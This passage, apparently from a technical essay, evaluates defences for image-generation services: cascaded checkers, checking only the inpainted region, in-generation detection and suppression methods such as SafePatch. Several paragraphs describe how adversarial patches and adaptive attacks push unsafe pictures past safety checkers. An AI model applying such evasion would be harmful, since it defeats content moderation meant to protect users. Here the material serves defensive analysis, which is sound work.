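Song and colleagues measured 0.134 seconds per image for ShieldGemma 2 and 1.04 seconds for GPT-5.4. If ShieldGemma 2 checks every image and passes 5% on to GPT-5.4, the average is 0.19 seconds, so 100,000 images take about 5 hours, compared with 29 hours for GPT-5.4 alone. LlavaGuard would also suit the first stage, because Helff and colleagues define its "unsafe" rating to mean that an image needs further examination.

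A cascade can reduce false positives, since the second stage can clear a harmless picture that the first scored in the uncertain range. It is weaker against patches, because a strong patch can push an unsafe picture's score below that range, as in the earlier example of human review. The first stage then passes the picture without sending it to the second, so improving the second stage cannot prevent these misses.

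One remedy is to run two lightweight checkers of different designs and send the images they disagree on to a reviewer. If their errors are independent, checkers A and B from the example would disagree on about 3,881 benign images, 178 ordinary unsafe images and six or seven of the ten patched images. The reviewer would see 21 benign images for every unsafe one. Images flagged by both checkers would be blocked without review, and only 40 benign images would be blocked this way.

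Reviewers also make mistakes: in Song and colleagues' test, which used images close to the limits of a policy, people were right about 88% to 90% of the time. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the system would wrongly block about 430 benign images in total, compared with 1,980 for A alone, and miss about 31 unsafe images instead of 108. This would require about 4,070 reviews per 100,000 images, and reviewers would have to look at the unsafe ones.

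An operator can also send a random sample of confidently passed pictures to the second stage. Sampling 1% would catch very few individual attacks, but a universal patch is reused across many pictures. If users submit 300 pictures with the same patch, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer notices the patch, the operator can search other pictures for it.

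## Checking the edited region or the generation process instead of the whole picture

Every checker that examines the whole picture also examines the patch. In inpainting, the operator can avoid this by checking the generated pixels separately, because the operator knows which pixels the user uploaded. Ordinary text-to-image generation has no uploaded background to remove, but the operator can look for signs of unsafe content while the model is generating the picture, or steer the model away from such content.

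### Checking the edited region on its own

The service already has the edited region as a mask M, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. A regional check could work like this:

1. Keep the mask that the generator used.
2. When the picture is finished, replace every pixel outside the mask with a fixed colour, such as grey.
3. If the region is small, crop the picture to it and enlarge the result.
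4. Run the safety checker on this version and on the whole picture, and block the picture if either looks unsafe.

For a finished picture y and a fill colour c, the input to the regional check is

y_R = M ⊙ y + (1 − M) ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. No pixel from outside the region enters y_R, so a patch in the background can't change the regional verdict directly. PatchCleanser's masks rely on the same argument, but they have to cover every place where a patch might be. Here one view is enough.

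The fill has to come before the crop, because a rectangular crop around an irregular region includes some of the uploaded background in its corners, where a patch could remain.

A patch can still affect the region indirectly. The generator uses the surrounding pixels as input, so it may continue part of the patch's pattern into the region. Re-encoding the picture or blending the region's edges can also leave traces of the patch just inside the region. Shrinking the mask by a few pixels before the check should remove most of these traces.

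The regional check adds one view instead of 36, so it causes fewer false positives. Suppose that all the pictures in the hypothetical service are edits: 99,000 benign, 990 ordinary unsafe and ten patched. Suppose also that each check alone wrongly flags 1% of benign pictures and misses 10% of unsafe ones, that scores are normally distributed, and that a picture's two scores have a correlation of 0.9. Adding the regional check then blocks about 450 more benign pictures, but it also catches nine patched pictures and about 31 ordinary unsafe ones that the first check missed. That is about 11 benign pictures blocked per additional catch, which is worthwhile if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive.

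The result depends on the regional check being as accurate as the ordinary one. If losing the background triples its false positive rate to 3% and its miss rate stays the same, the number of benign pictures flagged per catch rises to about 53.

### What the checker loses without the background

Checking a region will probably produce more false positives than checking the whole picture, although this is inferred from how checkers work, not from tests on cropped pictures. A swimsuit looks more sexual against plain grey than on a beach. A breastfeeding mother also looks more sexual when the baby is outside the region, as does a surgical photograph without the hospital or a marble nude without the museum. Stable Diffusion's checker already blocks some swimsuit pictures with the background in place.

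Enlarging the region may add to the false positives. If the region is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the picture, cropping to it gives it 16 times as many of the checker's input pixels. This counteracts the dilution of a small explicit figure, but it also enlarges a harmless area of bare skin.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence by mapping where a detector found nudity in four generated pictures. The scores were highest at the chest and lower body and lower in backgrounds and faces, which suggests that a regional check can recognise nudity without the background. The researchers also found that bare bellies and armpits were hard to suppress, which they suggest is because both appear in many harmless pictures. A crop of a torso may show little besides a bare belly and armpits.

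An operator could set a separate threshold for the regional check, using benign edits that include swimwear, medical pictures and art. Including a margin of real background around the region would restore some context but also leave room for a patch.

In other cases the region looks harmless, but its surroundings make the picture unsafe. For example, a regenerated knife is unremarkable on a chopping board but threatening at someone's throat. Only the whole-picture check can detect this, and a patch can fool that check.

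The user also chooses the region, so someone could upload an explicit picture and ask the service to change only the sky, and the regional check would examine only the sky. The operator would still need to protect the whole-picture check, for example with the masked views described earlier. A series of small edits could also produce unsafe content that no single region shows. The service can combine the masks from all the edits and check the combined area, but it loses that record if the user downloads the picture and uploads it again.

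### Detecting unsafe content during generation

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current version of the picture, taking the prompt into account. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, classify that prediction instead of the finished picture. They call the method In-Generation Detection, or IGD. If x is the current noisy version, t the step and c the embedding of the prompt, IGD computes

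ε_t = ε_θ(x, t, c) and verdict = f(ε_t)

where ε_θ is the generator's own network and f is a small classifier with five layers. IGD runs at the fifth of 50 steps and stops the generation if the verdict is "unsafe".

Yang and colleagues trained f on 1,400 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, and 1,400 captions from MSCOCO. The I2P prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. The training data included no adversarial prompts, which people or programs reword to get past a filter, but the test used both adversarial and non-adversarial prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. The table compares IGD with two of the seven prompt filters in the study. It gives each method's false positive rate at the threshold where that method catches 95% of the unsafe prompts.

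| Method | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, adversarial prompts | False positive rate, ordinary prompts | False positive rate, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 57.5% | 66.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 65.2% | 56.9% | 15.1% |
| IGD | 91.0% | 93.9% | 26.1% | 7.4% |

IGD did much better than the prompt filters, but the study did not compare it with a safety checker that examines finished pictures.

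IGD has fewer false positives in the adversarial test than in the ordinary one, mainly because the unsafe prompts differ. The benign prompts are MSCOCO captions in both tests. The adversarial test covers only sexual content, while the ordinary one covers all seven categories and includes more unsafe prompts that are hard for IGD to detect. Catching 95% of the unsafe prompts in the ordinary test therefore requires a much lower threshold, which also flags more benign prompts. At IGD's default threshold, the published accuracies and miss rates imply a false positive rate of about 8% or 9% in both tests.

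The false positive rate at 95% recall is also unstable. For unaltered sexual prompts from I2P, it was 26% in a sample of 100 and 6% in another sample of 200. With 100 unsafe prompts, the threshold depends on the five or so that are hardest to catch.

Even at its default false positive rate of 8%, IGD would stop about 7,900 of the hypothetical service's 99,000 benign pictures. Yang and colleagues reduced the false positive rate at 95% recall from 26.1% to 5.9% on the ordinary prompts by using the predicted noise from all the steps they tested. But the service then has to finish each picture before checking it, so it no longer saves computation.

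Another problem is that Yang and colleagues labelled every I2P prompt unsafe, whatever picture it produced. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, drew a test set from I2P in the same way, used the same generator and found that only 41% of the pictures were unsafe according to automatic classifiers. If IGD stops 95% of such prompts, it stops at least 54 of every 59 that would produce harmless pictures. That is a false positive rate of at least about 92% for an operator who judges the picture, though an operator who judges the request may accept it.

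IGD was trained on I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, so it may also have partly learned to separate paintings from photographs. I2P prompts come from a gallery of user-written prompts, and in Zhang and colleagues' examples they produced classical or painterly nudes. MSCOCO captions describe everyday photographs. A detector that learned this difference would stop too many benign requests for art, and the tests on MSCOCO captions would not reveal it.

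### What in-generation tests leave open about patches

All of IGD's tests start from a prompt, with no uploaded picture. In inpainting, the generator also receives the user's background, and its network uses information from across the picture to predict the noise, so a background patch could affect the prediction even inside the edited region. Restricting IGD to that region would therefore not guarantee that the patch has no effect, whereas filling the background does guarantee this for the regional check. A patch made for a finished-picture checker might well have no effect on IGD, but that needs a test with uploaded images.

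*FlowGuard* (2026) points out that strong noise in the early steps hides signs of unsafe content, making early detection difficult, and that detectors are hard to transfer between generators that represent pictures differently. It therefore decodes an approximate picture from the intermediate state and filters out fine detail before classifying the picture.

Han and Lee use a similar estimate of the finished picture. A small network scores it every few steps, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets how strongly to steer the generator away from unsafe content. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 41% to 21% on ordinary prompts. Han and Lee also tested adaptive attacks on the scoring network. The strongest one, which accounted for both the scoring and the steering, raised its miss rate from 4% to 17%. These attacks changed the generator's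 internal state, which users of a hosted service normally can't reach, but they show that moving the check into the generator doesn't make it immune to attack.

### Suppressing unsafe content instead of blocking the picture

Disciplined Diffusion returns an altered picture instead of a refusal:

1. Compare the prompt's embedding with stored examples of harmful and benign prompts, and compute a safety score.
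2. If the prompt looks benign, return the picture unchanged.
3. Otherwise, generate a provisional picture, divide its compressed version into a grid and add noise to one cell at a time.
4. Measure how much each change reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful concepts. If x is the provisional picture, x_ij the version with noise in cell (i, j), r the combined embedding of the harmful concepts and S the similarity, the cell's score is max{0, S(x, r) − S(x_ij, r)}.
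5. Blur the cells with high scores and return the result.

On four sets of prompts for sexual images, this method removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that an automatic detector found when no defence was used. Stable Diffusion's safety checker removed 71.2% to 74.7%. But some of the reported details are inconsistent. A later test of the same method on one of these sets gives 92.8% instead of 99.5%. At the chosen setting, Stable Diffusion's checker still judged the outputs for 14% to 20% of the prompts harmful. Zhang and colleagues also describe some outputs as new compositions with fully clothed figures, which blurring alone can't produce, so the published steps may be incomplete.

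A background patch could not change the first decision, which depends only on the prompt, but it might mislead the search for harmful cells, because that search uses CLIP embeddings of the whole picture. The method could then blur the wrong area.

SafePatch, from Meng and colleagues, changes the generation itself. (Despite its name, it has nothing to do with adversarial patches.) It leaves the original model frozen and adds a trained copy of part of its network, which corrects the predicted noise at every step:

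ε_new = ε_θ(z, t, c) + S(z, t, c, s)

Here z is the noisy picture in compressed form, S is the added module and s is an instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". Each training example pairs an unsafe prompt and an instruction with a safe picture that keeps the rest of the scene. Meng and colleagues also trained the module on ordinary captioned photographs, so it would learn to add nothing when the prompt is benign.

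The table shows the share of I2P pictures that two automatic classifiers judged unsafe, and the quality of pictures generated from benign MSCOCO captions. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption, and higher is better. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, and lower is better. ESD and SafeGen are two earlier methods that modify the generator to remove unsafe concepts.

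| Defence | Unsafe pictures, I2P | CLIP score, benign captions | FID, benign captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 31.28 | 25.22 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 21% | 30.21 | 25.99 |
| ESD | 20% | 30.41 | 24.58 |
| SafeGen | 11% | 30.61 | 29.96 |
| SafePatch | 7% | 31.46 | 24.90 |

SafePatch produced the lowest share of unsafe pictures, with no measurable loss of quality on benign captions. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because one of the two classifiers that judged the pictures, NudeNet, had also helped select the training pictures. Under one prompt attack, SafePatch reduced the unsafe share from 55% to 9%, but an older method, SLD, reduced it to 3%. Under another attack, SafePatch reduced the share from 96% to 24% for violence and from 81% to 6% for nudity.

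Suppression could help against background patches because a patch has nothing to hide if the generator produces nothing unsafe. A patch designed to fool a checker would not necessarily disable SafePatch. But Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only write prompts, so uploaded images remain untested. Suppression also can't remove explicit content that the user uploaded outside the edited region.

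### Altering a benign picture or blocking it

A defence that never refuses a request has no false positive rate in the usual sense, but it can still spoil benign pictures. To compare the two costs, count a blocked benign picture as a loss of 1 and an altered one as a loss of h, where h is between 0 and 1. If blocking affects a share f_b of benign pictures and altering affects a share f_a, altering costs less when

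f_a × h < f_b

A checker that wrongly blocks 1.24% of benign pictures therefore causes the same average loss as a defence that alters every picture with an average loss of 0.0124, or one that makes 1.24% of pictures useless and leaves the rest alone. Users would notice the difference between these two defences, even though both get the same average quality score.

Meng and colleagues measured both kinds of defence by the average CLIP score on benign captions. Stable Diffusion's checker lowered the score by 1.07 points, more than ESD or SafeGen did. SLD at its strongest setting, which steers every picture, lowered it by 2.18 points. If the checker's loss came entirely from blocked pictures, which it replaces with black ones, and black pictures score zero, then it blocked 3.4% of the benign pictures. If black pictures score above zero, it blocked more. The estimate is rough, because random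 differences between generated pictures may explain part of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches more directly, testing one version of their system that blocks flagged prompts and another that blurs parts of the picture. The average score on benign captions was 24.56 without a defence, 24.38 with blocking and 24.45 with blurring. Blurring therefore reduced the score by about 40% less than blocking did, although differences this small could be partly due to chance. When they applied the localised blurring to every prompt, the score fell to 23.60. They don't report how many benign prompts the system flagged.

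Altering has another effect that these scores don't measure. A user whose picture is blocked knows it and can appeal or rephrase the request. Someone who asks for a breast self-examination diagram and gets one with the chest blurred can't use it, but the service may record the request as successful. Zhang and colleagues regard the lack of a clear refusal as an advantage because it gives attackers less information, but it also gives honest users less information.

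MSCOCO captions are also an easy test, because few of them describe anything near a policy's limits. Harmless prompts that sound risky, like those in *OVERT*, would test these defences better, especially if requests for medical pictures, swimwear and classical art were added. An operator could generate each picture with and without the defence from the same random starting noise, then ask people whether the altered version still fits the request. An altered picture that no longer fits should count as a false positive, just like a blocked one.
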